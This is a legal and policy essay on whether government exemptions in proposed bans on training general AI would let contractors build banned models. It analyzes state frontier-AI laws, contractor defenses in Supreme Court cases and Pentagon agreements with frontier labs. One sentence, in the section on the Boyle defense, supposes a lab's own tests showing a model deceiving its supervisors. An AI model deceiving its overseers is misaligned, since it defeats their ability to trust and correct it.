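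New York and Illinois have copied California's exemption for lawful federal activity. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois act has the same carve-outs as California's law and New York's RAISE Act. New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the RAISE Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, though Illinois delays some duties for another year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard.

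The three states share a definition, but they may not all yield to federal contracts. California put its contract clause in the closing provisions, apart from the definition of catastrophic risk, and another state could adopt either without the other. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* likewise has separate sections on scope and exceptions. The difference matters to contractors because the contract clause can suspend a company's own duties, which the harm clause mostly cannot do.

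A harm clause would be an odd fit for a ban. The Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence depends partly on harm, namely the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. If the definition excluded harm from lawful federal activity, an agency might argue that its own system fell outside the definition because the agency would only use it lawfully. But the agency's conduct would be lawful only if the ban or another law already allowed it to have the system, so the exclusion would apply only if the agency already had the permission it needed. A company that trained the system would have an even weaker case, because its own work would not be federal activity on the better reading of the phrase.

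### The five cases under each wording

The table below puts each wording into a hypothetical ban on training general AI. It assumes that the drafters add "developed" to the European wording and make clear that it covers models. It also assumes that courts apply the words as written and do not extend the state's own protection to its contractors. "Exempt" means that the company may lawfully train the model. Whether the company may also keep the model or profit from it privately depends on the remaining premises and on the contract.

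The first two cases involve only permitted AI, so they need no exemption. The wordings give different results for the government-held and company-held models, but the location of the weights makes no difference to whether the company may do the training. None of the texts requires a company to train or store a model on government premises. The speculative model is exempt only under the purpose wording, unless a company that already has a defense contract can persuade a court that its unrequested project is connected with that contract.

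| Case | State alone (Illinois, or silence) | Purpose (EU AI Act) | Contract (Colorado, 2024) | Conflict with a contract (California) | Harm (California, New York, Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed tool | No exemption needed | No exemption needed | No exemption needed | No exemption needed | No exemption needed |
| Adapted model | No exemption needed | No exemption needed | No exemption needed | No exemption needed | No exemption needed |
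| Government-held model | Ban applies | Exempt while the purpose is exclusively military or national security | Exempt | Exempt if the contract requires the training | Ban probably applies |
| Company-held model | Ban applies | Exempt, but private use of the model breaches the ban | Exempt; private use open to dispute | Exempt if the contract requires the training; optional private use breaches the ban | Ban probably applies |
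| Speculative model | Ban applies | Exempt if the company can show an exclusively military or national security purpose | Ban applies, unless the work is connected with an existing contract | Ban applies | Ban applies |

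## When courts treat a contractor as the state

If a ban exempts the government but doesn't mention companies, a contractor can still ask a court to treat its work as the government's own. American contractors have made that argument for more than eighty years, usually when sued for damages. The Supreme Court has accepted it only where the government lawfully told the contractor to do what it did, and the Court ruled against contractors twice in 2026.

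A company's chances in court also depend on whether a state or Congress passed the ban. Several of the relevant doctrines exist to stop states from interfering with federal business, so they might help a lab that broke a Californian ban on general AI, but not one that broke a federal ban such as the Sanders–Casar bill. Against a federal ban, the lab would have to rely mainly on Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co., a 1940 Supreme Court case about a contractor's work on the Missouri River.

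### Work the government authorized and directed

That precedent is the Supreme Court's *Yearsley v. Ross Const Co* (1940). The federal government had hired a construction company to build dikes in the Missouri River to make it easier to navigate. The dikes shifted the current, which carried away about 95 acres of the Yearsleys' land, and the company's paddle steamers sped up the erosion. The Yearsleys sued the company and lost, because nobody disputed that the government had "authorized and directed" the work under an act of Congress. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that courts had held government agents liable for injuring people when the agent exceeded his authority or the government had not validly conferred it. Any claim for the value of the lost land had to be made against the government.

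Contractors often call this defense "derivative sovereign immunity", which implies that the state's immunity passes to them with the contract. The Supreme Court rejected that view in February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced by FindLaw). GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado for the federal government. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, alleged that GEO forced detainees to clean the common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them a dollar a day for other work. He claimed that the cleaning policy broke a federal law against forced labor and that the dollar-a-day program broke Colorado's rule against unjust enrichment. GEO answered that its contract authorized both policies. The trial judge found nothing in the contract that instructed GEO to adopt them, and GEO appealed before trial.

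All nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait to appeal. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explains that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defense on the merits, meaning an argument that it obeyed the law. An immunity, by contrast, protects a defendant even if the conduct was unlawful, and the government's immunity does not pass to those who act on its behalf. A contractor loses the defense if it acted under an illegal authorization or went beyond a legal one. An AI lab would therefore have to show that its customer had lawfully authorized the training, not just that the customer was exempt from the ban. It might have to go through a whole trial before an appeals court considered the defense.

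The hardest question is whether an agency could lawfully authorize a company to train a banned model. The company's best argument comes from Kagan's account of *Yearsley*, in which the dike builder was not liable because the government had the legal right to flood the land and had properly delegated that right by contract. If Congress leaves the Defense Department free to build general AI, the department arguably has a similar right to delegate. Reading the exemption more narrowly would also exclude the contractors the department relies on.

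The opposing argument is that an exemption from a prohibition doesn't include the power to exempt others. An ambulance driver may run a red light, but the hospital can't give its laundry service the same privilege by contract. *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) supports this view up to a point. The Navy hired Campbell-Ewald, an advertising company, for a recruiting campaign. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2016), the contract gave the Navy oversight of the work, and the Navy approved the company's plan to use text messages. Mondaq reports that messages went to people who had not agreed to receive them, contrary to the Navy's directions. Jose Gomez, who allegedly received one, sued under the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

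Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in the majority opinion, quoted by Courthouse News, that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's prohibitions did not apply to the United States or its agencies, but that contractors do not share the government's unqualified immunity. The act therefore left a contractor in much the same position as a ban that exempted only the state would. But Campbell-Ewald, the contractor in the case, had allegedly ignored the Navy's instructions as well as the law, and the holding in SCOTUSblog's *Campbell-Ewald Company v. Gomez* mentions both. The decision doesn't settle what would happen to a company that broke a federal statute because an agency told it to.

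Following orders probably wouldn't be enough to protect that company. According to Faegre Drinker (2016), another law firm, a contractor loses the protection if it knew or should have known that its conduct violated a clearly established right. A frontier lab could hardly claim not to know about a ban on general AI, although a public ban might not give any individual a "right" in this sense.

Justice Clarence Thomas discusses a much older naval case in the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). During an undeclared war with France, a Captain Little seized a Danish ship on the orders of the Secretary of the Navy. The Court decided in 1804 that the orders exceeded the authority Congress had given the president, and that Little owed the ship's owner damages even though he had acted with "pure intention". By the same reasoning, a contract signed by a Pentagon official would be a doubtful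 defense for a company that Congress had told to stop.

A contractor's defense would depend largely on what else Congress had done. If an agency were free of the ban only because a court read "person" to exclude governments, a judge would have little reason to think Congress wanted the agency to hire companies for the same work. But suppose Congress expressly exempted the Defense Department, then funded a general AI program knowing that a private lab would carry it out. The lab would be in nearly the same position as the dike builder, whose work Congress had authorized in a 1927 act, and a court might well accept its defense.

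### Equipment built to government specifications

The other well-known defense concerns the design of military equipment. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after his aircraft crashed off the Virginia coast. His father sued the manufacturer under state law, claiming that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outward, so the manufacturer could not have satisfied both the contract and the father's view of Virginia law.

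In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), a 5–4 majority held that a manufacturer can escape liability under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

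The majority in *Boyle* started from the rule that people cannot sue the federal government for discretionary decisions, such as its choice of a helicopter design. It reasoned that a judgment against the manufacturer for building that design would undermine the government's discretion. *Boyle* therefore governs when state law must give way to a federal interest, and it would not help a company that had broken a federal ban. It could matter if a state banned general AI, or if people injured by a military model sued the lab that made it.

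AI labs would have difficulty meeting the requirement for reasonably precise specifications, because much of their defense work is likely to take place under prototype agreements, which agencies often choose when they don't yet know exactly what they want. In *Hencely*, the Supreme Court repeated two examples of loose orders that give a supplier little protection. A supplier generally has no defense if the government bought a stock model. It also has none if the government ordered an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity and left the construction to the manufacturer, because the manufacturer could have delivered that capacity and still added whatever safety feature state law required.

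An agreement for a lab to build a model that can plan supply routes or find flaws in enemy software is like the order for an air conditioner, because it specifies the result and lets the lab choose the data, the training method and the safeguards. If someone sued over a missing safeguard, the lab would probably have to defend its choice under ordinary state law.

However, the specifications need to be precise only about the feature at issue in the case. An agreement could be vague about nearly everything else and still require the lab to train a model with at least 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If state law prohibited any training above 10<sup>26</sup>, the lab could not obey both, and it would have a reasonable argument that the state law must give way. Conversely, a hundred pages of detail about chips and passwords would not help a lab that sold a copy of the model to a bank, unless the agreement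 required the sale.

Approval is another weak point. The *Boyle* majority wanted to be sure that a government officer, and not just the manufacturer, had considered the disputed feature. In a prototype project, the lab might write the training plan and send it to a program manager for a signature. If the manager lacked the expertise to assess the plan, which is plausible when most of the experts work for the labs, a court could doubt that the government had made any decision worth protecting. The defense also carries a duty to warn, so a lab whose own tests had shown the model deceiving its supervisors would have to tell the agency or lose the defense. The duty would not cover dangers the lab hadn't discovered, and a new kind of system could have many of those.

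Before 2026, lower courts had given some contractors much wider protection. *Hencely* arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The attacker was a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a Fluor subcontractor, under a military program that required contractors to hire Afghans. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a soldier who had stopped to question the attacker. Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible because it had let the man take tools he didn't need and move around the base without an escort. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

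The federal appeals court ruled for Fluor, holding that injured people could not bring state-law claims against contractors who took part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractors had disobeyed the military. That rule could have protected a lab whose model helped to choose targets, whatever mistakes the lab had made. The Supreme Court rejected it 6–3. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a contractor has no *Boyle* defense for conduct that the government "neither ordered nor authorized". The Justice Department had supported Fluor, so an agency's support doesn't guarantee that its contractor will win.

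Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution gives the power to make war only to Congress and the president, and that a state therefore cannot regulate security on a base in a war zone. He also warned that a trial could expose sensitive documents and force commanders to testify about policy. Those risks would be greater in litigation over a secret AI program. But Alito objected to interference by states, so his argument gives a contractor no reason to disregard a ban that Congress enacted.

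### State bans and federal contractors

A state ban would raise a separate constitutional doctrine, intergovernmental immunity, which prevents states from taxing or directly regulating the federal government. Contractors mostly lack this immunity. The Supreme Court said in *Hencely* that states can regulate or tax federal contractors "on the same terms as any private company" unless a statute provides otherwise. During the Second World War, the Court allowed Pennsylvania to enforce its minimum milk prices against a dairy that supplied an army base, despite the dairy's argument that this interfered with Congress's power to support armies.

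The contractors in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982) were much closer to the federal government. They ran and maintained its nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia and paid the bills with federal money. The Supreme Court still allowed New Mexico to tax them. A company shares the government's immunity from state tax only if the two are so closely connected that they cannot realistically be viewed as separate, at least for the activity being taxed. If companies that ran nuclear weapons laboratories did not qualify, a frontier lab with its own shareholders and civilian customers surely wouldn't, and moving its engineers into a government building would probably not change that.

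States still may not single out federal contractors for worse treatment. Washington State had made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim workers' compensation, which raised costs for their employers and ultimately for the federal government. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held the law unconstitutional because it discriminated against the government and its contractors. A state ban on general AI that applied only to Pentagon suppliers would fail for the same reason, but a ban that applied to everyone would pass this particular test.

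A general ban could still fail for conflicting with federal law. A ban on training would stop the Pentagon's supplier from delivering at all, whereas milk-price regulation only made the army's milk more expensive. The closest precedent may be *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), in which Arkansas had convicted a builder for working on an Air Force base without a state license. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the licensing rule would have let Arkansas overrule the federal government's choice of contractor under a federal procurement statute. A lab whose contract required banned training would have a good chance of defeating a state prosecution on similar grounds, particularly if Congress had approved the program. The result would be close to that under California's frontier AI law, which does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

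### How Congress shielded contractors from patent suits

Congress has sometimes deliberately extended the government's legal position to contractors. The clearest example is a patent law, section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (Wiley Rein, 2026) describes its history. An early version let patent owners claim compensation from the government when it used their inventions, but did not mention contractors. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that the statute did not protect a shipbuilder from a patent suit, even though it was building warships to the Navy's detailed specifications. The country was at war and needed the ships, and within months Congress amended the law to cover contractors.

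Under the current text of *Patent and copyright cases* in the U.S. Code, if a contractor, a subcontractor or "any person, firm, or corporation" uses a patented invention for the government and with its authorization or consent, the use counts as the government's own. The patent owner can recover compensation only from the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims. A parallel provision covers copyright.

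Courts have read section 1498 generously. AeroVironment was a subcontractor on Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter, and the owners of a patent on rotary-wing drones sued the company. They lost because the government had consented to the use of any patented invention under the contract and all its subcontracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has a standard clause for this consent. It also lets the government require contractors to reimburse it for patent claims over commercial products, so an agency can protect a supplier from a lawsuit and still make the supplier pay. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* notes that a contractor gets no protection if it chooses a patented method that the contract neither requires nor authorizes.

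Section 1498 weakens the case for reading contractors into a ban that doesn't mention them, because it shows that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to. Thomas made a similar point in *Hencely*, citing statutes that shield certain health centers and contractors in the atomic weapons testing program. The 1918 decision is an especially awkward precedent for an AI lab, since a statute written for the government did not cover the shipbuilder even though the Navy had given it detailed instructions.

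Copying the section's wording into a ban on general AI would also be risky. A lab's authorized training would count as the government's training, and so would the work of a lab that supplied the Pentagon through Palantir. In patent law this does the patent owner fairly little harm, because the government pays in the company's place. But a ban on general AI is meant to prevent a danger to the public, and making the government pay for the company's actions would not reduce that danger.

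### The company-held and speculative models

Suppose a federal ban exempts only the government, and a company holds the model it trained for the Pentagon. If a court accepts that the Pentagon could lawfully delegate the work, the *Yearsley* defense covers the training and whatever storage the contract requires. It would be much harder to apply the defense to private use. Distilling the model into a commercial product does not carry out the government's wishes, and GEO's trouble with the defense began when a judge found that its contract had not directed it to adopt the disputed policies.

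A contract that expressly allowed private use would make the case harder to decide, since the company could argue that it stayed within its authority. But the Pentagon would be authorizing something beyond its purposes, and a court would have good reason to doubt that a military exemption gave the Pentagon that power.

None of these doctrines protects a company that trains a model on speculation. No agency has authorized or directed the training, so the company has no *Yearsley* defense. If the Pentagon later buys the finished model, it is buying something close to a stock product, which usually rules out *Boyle* as well. The hope of a future contract doesn't create a conflict between state and federal law, and nobody has given the consent that a clause like section 1498 would require. The first premise of the loophole argument is therefore false for a speculative developer unless the written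 exemption covers that developer, as a purpose exemption might.

*Yearsley*, *Boyle* and the two decisions of 2026 all arose from civil suits, and no court has settled how far they would protect a defendant charged under a criminal ban. A judge might be reluctant to send an engineer to prison for following a contract with the Defense Department. Federal criminal law has a public authority defense for people who acted on an official's instructions, but most courts require that the official actually had the power to authorize the act. The defense would therefore usually depend on whether the Pentagon could lawfully authorize a company to break the ban.

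The administration that had ordered the model would be unlikely to prosecute the company for building it. But the company would still have no exemption, and federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, long enough for a new president to take office. With prison sentences at stake, a lab's lawyers would probably tell it to get contractors written into the exemption before it started training.

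## What frontier labs and Palantir build for defense agencies

An exemption that covers companies becomes a loophole only if the state uses those companies to build what the ban forbids. The second premise of the loophole argument is that the state would do this, and its defenders usually cite the growing list of contracts between the Pentagon and the frontier labs. But "building AI for the military" can mean giving an agency access to a model the company has already trained, adapting that model to the agency's work, or training a new one. Only training a banned model clearly requires an exemption, though heavy adaptation might too.

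### The July 2025 agreements

The best-documented contracts are the four that the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million over two years. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out several steps of a task, such as searching records and drafting a report, without a person prompting each one (CDAO, 2025). It described its approach as "commercial-first" and valued the labs' talent as much as their technology.

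All four are other transaction agreements, and the journalist Jack Poulson points out that the government doesn't have to list these on USASpending.gov, its public spending database. Most public knowledge of their terms comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The government blacked out many passages before releasing the pages.

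Under all four agreements, the companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, the department's plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets (test problems built around military tasks). In return, they brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. They also join tabletop exercises, in which officials and engineers talk through an invented crisis.

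Labs may be able to use the benchmarks to improve their models. For example, a lab that can measure how badly its model reads radar reports can keep training it until it reads them well. The contract language quoted by The Intercept also provides for briefings that "inform development / release of technologies", so the department expects its briefings to influence what the labs build. The terms covering data determine whether a lab may use such material in its commercial models.

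The Pentagon also depends on the labs for forecasts. Under the agreements, the labs predict the risks of coming models so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She is right about the conflict. The clause also suggests that in 2025 the department didn't think it could foresee the next generation of models without asking their developers. If so, it would have trouble training those models itself.

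All four agreements also include a clause about future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This could mean that a lab repeatedly fine-tunes a military copy of its model, which would be adaptation. It could also mean that a lab uses complaints from military users to fix problems in its next general model, in which case defense work would be shaping the commercial product. Under either reading, the Pentagon is not commissioning a new general model.

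A later OpenAI document lists a more specific task, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", among OpenAI's required deliverables, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon call this document a draft and dispute a clause in it about how seldom the models should refuse requests. But the same phrase appears as a heading in an amendment dated 27 February 2026, above text that the government fully redacted. "Refinement" suggests adapting existing models, though the redacted text might describe more.

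The February amendment also has OpenAI place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. The engineers help government staff install and use the system. A software company might do the same for any large customer, and the work doesn't involve training a new model. But OpenAI's staff will see firsthand what the military wants from AI and where current models fail.

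The sums committed suggest modest projects, at least at first. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award, about one percent of the ceiling. The government contract database HigherGov now lists the agreement at $1,999,999, one dollar more than at the start, although the end date has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. HigherGov lists Anthropic's and Google's agreements at $1,999,998 each. All three carry the product code federal buyers use for business software delivered as a service.

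Two million dollars would not pay for a frontier training run, which costs at least tens of millions. The full $200 million ceiling might, and the database may not include all the money the Pentagon added later, so training remains possible. But a department that wanted its own frontier model would probably have started with more than $2 million.

HigherGov (2025) lists a smaller, $3.5 million agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command for "AI platform training". This probably means teaching Cyber Command's staff rather than training a model, because the contract's product code belongs to the federal category for education.

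### How Claude reached secret networks

Palantir has built a large business around getting AI labs' models to intelligence analysts, which the labs can't easily do themselves. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, sensor reports and other intelligence on a shared map, and officers use it to find and choose targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude was running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit before most of its competitors were on those networks.

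Anthropic first trained Claude for its ordinary customers. Under a partnership that Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced in 2024, Amazon ran the model in data centers approved for secret work, and Palantir connected it to its own software. When an analyst asks such a system which roads trucks used near a depot last week, the software typically finds the relevant records that the analyst has clearance to see, sends them to the model with the question, and displays the answer. The model uses secret records to answer, but its weights do not change.

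Palantir's defense work is difficult and valuable, and smaller companies do similar work. Fortune (2026) describes one example, Ask Sage, a platform that thousands of Defense Department teams use. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, estimates the market at about $2 billion, which may be high because he sells the product. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* reports that Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous systems, have increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors.

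Palantir can do all of this without training a general model, and the work doesn't teach it how to train one. If Claude disappeared, Palantir would still have the database connections, access rules and screens, but it would need another company's model to use with them. An integrator therefore seldom needs an exemption from a ban on general AI for its own work. However, if it ran a banned model for an agency and lawfully collected the answers, it could use them to distill its own model, which the ban would otherwise prevent. The danger would then come from the integrator's access to a lab's system, which much writing about "Palantir's AI" confuses with the integrator's own work.

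President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, including Claude, after the company and the Pentagon fell out over the terms of use. More than six months later, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was still finishing a fast-tracked move to other suppliers. Officials had a strong reason to distrust private suppliers, but they replaced Claude with several other private models rather than building their own.

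This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, but it shows only that the Pentagon can do without any particular lab, not without all of them. The switch was also possible only because several companies were already selling comparable models. Under a ban, an agency that fell out with its one supplier of general AI could not buy it elsewhere.

### The agreements for classified networks

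OpenAI took over part of Anthropic's role under the agreement it signed on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes a service that runs only in the cloud. OpenAI operates and can update the "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around the model. The company says it isn't supplying models without safety training or installing any models on devices in the field, such as drones. It also promises to keep staff with security clearances involved.

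OpenAI is therefore selling access to its system while keeping considerable control over it. If a future contract applied the same arrangement to a banned model, the result would resemble the company-held case more than the government-held one, even if the chips were in a secure building.

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced a much wider set of agreements to bring AI onto classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that the agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, for top secret and other highly sensitive information.

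Of those eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (whose AI business now makes xAI's Grok models) supply frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out computing power, which lets the Pentagon use existing secure data centers instead of building new ones, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Nvidia's agreement centers on Nemotron, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, also plans to publish its models, but TechSpot reported that it hadn't released any yet.

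A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies in the announcement were already on contract while others were still finalizing the details. The Pentagon gave no dates or prices. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had already announced, according to *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies*, an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. A tally of defense AI contracts that counted this agreement twice would overstate how much the state relies on the labs.

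Open models make the government less dependent on AI companies. When a company publishes a model's weights, government staff can copy them into a secret facility, inspect the model and fine-tune it without the company's help or permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cited open models as part of his effort not to rely on a single supplier. But open models would be little help with general AI under a ban, because companies couldn't legally train such a model and so couldn't publish one. The government could still adapt older, lawful models, and if those were good enough for the military, it would have less reason to commission anything else.

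### ChatGPT and Grok for office work

Most military employees encounter these models in routine office work. The Pentagon opened the website GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Staff can use ChatGPT Mil to discuss documents, organize projects and set up custom assistants for repetitive tasks like filling out travel forms.

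The Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that the site had 1.7 million users by the end of August, out of a workforce of about three million. He also reports that ChatGPT Mil keeps its data inside the military's environment and that OpenAI won't train its models on that data. If OpenAI keeps to this, the most widely used military version of ChatGPT gives the company money and publicity but no training data.

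A military label therefore doesn't show that a company has built a military model. ChatGPT Mil may differ from ordinary ChatGPT mainly in its login page, its security approvals and where it stores files. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who previously worked in the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop that access to several models would give staff capabilities civilians already have in everyday life. Most of these products are installed tools, in the terms of the five test cases.

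It would stay in that category only as long as the commercial model stayed lawful. A ban with a broad definition could reach models that labs now sell to everyone, perhaps including OpenAI's Astra. The Pentagon would then be using a banned system to fill out travel forms, and would have to either give up the newer models or bring their makers under the exemption, even though it had never planned a general AI program. This may be the most likely way for today's contracts to lead to the loophole, because nobody would have to order anything new.

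### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data. Until then, language models could read classified records when answering questions, but nobody was known to have trained them on such records. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes the report. A copy of a company's model would be trained in a data center approved for secret projects. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

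A model that searches a thousand old surveillance reports can answer questions about the ones it finds, while a model trained on those reports might learn what a certain kind of convoy usually does next and apply the pattern to a convoy that appears in none of them. The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the models performed before using classified data.

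This kind of training also creates a security problem. It's easier to keep a user without clearance out of a database of secret reports than to keep them from learning one fact stored in a model's weights. Aalok Mehta, who has led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned in a comment reported in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* that if the whole department shared a model, staff might get answers based on information they weren't allowed to see. The obvious remedy is a separate version for each clearance level, but that would mean more adaptation work and more copies to guard.

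Both accounts describe separate military versions of existing models, and Engadget names OpenAI and xAI as the likely suppliers. The plan is therefore to adapt models that companies have already built for the market, although every headline about it uses the word "train." The government would end up with a specialized copy of each participating company's model.

It isn't publicly clear whether the plan has gone ahead. In September, Vincent reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, so companies have probably adapted some models. But a company can tune a model without classified data, using unclassified manuals or examples of how officers want it to answer. OpenAI's signed February amendment, which has a redacted section on refining mission models, is equally consistent with the use of classified or unclassified data. The Pentagon hasn't announced that any company has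 trained a language model on classified records.

The Pentagon's proposal is still only a plan, but it shows that keeping a frontier model in government hands is practical. The Pentagon evidently thinks it can bring the model into a secure facility, change the weights there, and keep most of the company's staff away from the data. Training a model from scratch would take far more chips and many more of the company's people than fine-tuning a copy. Still, an agency that wanted to commission general AI and keep it outside the lab's own data center could start with this approach.

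### What the Pentagon has not bought

One objection to the second premise is that none of these agreements is known to pay for a new general model. The companies trained Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok with money from investors and commercial customers, and would have done so without Pentagon contracts. Defense agencies then bought access to the models, along with some adaptation. On the public record, the state relies on the labs roughly as it relies on Microsoft for Word, which the Pentagon licenses but does not need in order to write documents.

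The public record is incomplete because some of the amended deliverables are blacked out and intelligence agencies publish even less than the Pentagon. An agency could have commissioned a general model in secret, but the project would need tens of thousands of specialized chips and hundreds of skilled people, and it would be hard to hide completely from the rest of a small industry. The lack of evidence is therefore some reason to doubt that such a project exists, though a weaker one than it would be for a program that had to publish its budget.

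No ban is in force, so no contract could yet pay for a model that a company is forbidden to build for itself. A more useful test is whether a contract pays for a model that the company would not have built for itself. As far as the released pages show, none of the four 2025 agreements does.

The closest example to the speculative case involves Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. In May 2026, Breaking Defense described the National Security Agency as reportedly using Mythos before the public could, even though the administration was trying to remove Anthropic from government. As far as is known, Anthropic trained the model for its own reasons, not to an order from the agency. Unlike the lab in the speculative case, Anthropic broke no ban and had many other potential customers.

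Defense agencies have been able to buy stronger models every few months, at a price kept low by sales to millions of other customers. If a defense ministry had grown used to that supply and lost it to a ban, and feared that a rival was still improving its own models, it would be under pressure to pay for training directly.

### Chinese and French suppliers

Other governments also buy military AI from private companies, though the private share varies. In 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and universities with military ties won many of the contracts, but most of the organizations that won more than one contract were companies that reported no state ownership.

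The count of AI contracts weakens the common idea that China builds its military AI inside the state while the United States hires companies. But it gives a firm that supplies image recognition for a drone the same weight as one that trains a language model, and there are many more firms of the first kind. Those firms could not build general AI, and a ban would mostly not affect their products. China's strongest general models come from commercial companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so Beijing would face much the same choice as Washington. However, Beijing has more power over its companies and more state institutes to which it could transfer their staff.

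In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that trains general-purpose models, for use across the ministry and several public research bodies. The systems are to run on infrastructure that France controls. The ministry has an AI agency with its own engineers, which manages the agreement, but it still went to a private company for the models. The agreement sets terms for later orders, so it establishes that Mistral can supply and adapt models, but not that France has asked for a new one.

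Where a model runs and who trains it are separate matters here, as they are in the Pentagon's plan. France insists on controlling the machines so that no foreign company or court can switch them off or read their data, but it could still depend on Mistral for every improvement to the model. A government that keeps the weights controls who can run the current system, but it may need the same company to build the next one.

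### Whether a state could train general AI alone

A government that wanted to avoid the labs would need chips and people. El Capitan, a United States government supercomputer for nuclear weapons research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, could train a large model. It has about 44,500 processors, each with a top speed of nearly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. At a third of its top speed, the whole machine would complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause, in about eight days, and 10<sup>26</sup> in under three months.

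These figures are optimistic. Hardware failures and other delays would slow a long training run, and the laboratory would have to stop using the machine to simulate nuclear warheads, which is what it was built for. Nobody knows how much computing general AI would take, and the largest private data centers now have several times as many chips as this machine. But the government could rent or buy more chips, and a ban would make that easier because the labs could no longer use all of theirs for frontier training. A chip shortage would delay a determined state by a year or two at most.

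Hiring experts would be the harder problem for a state program. Training a frontier model depends on thousands of small decisions about data, hardware and method, and much of what the labs have learned about them is unpublished. The Pentagon seems to have few people with this knowledge, since it pays the labs for forecasts and has OpenAI place engineers with its commands. A state program would have to compete with companies that pay their best researchers millions of dollars a year. It would also have to turn away many good candidates, because much of the field's workforce in America comes from abroad and would have difficulty getting a security clearance.

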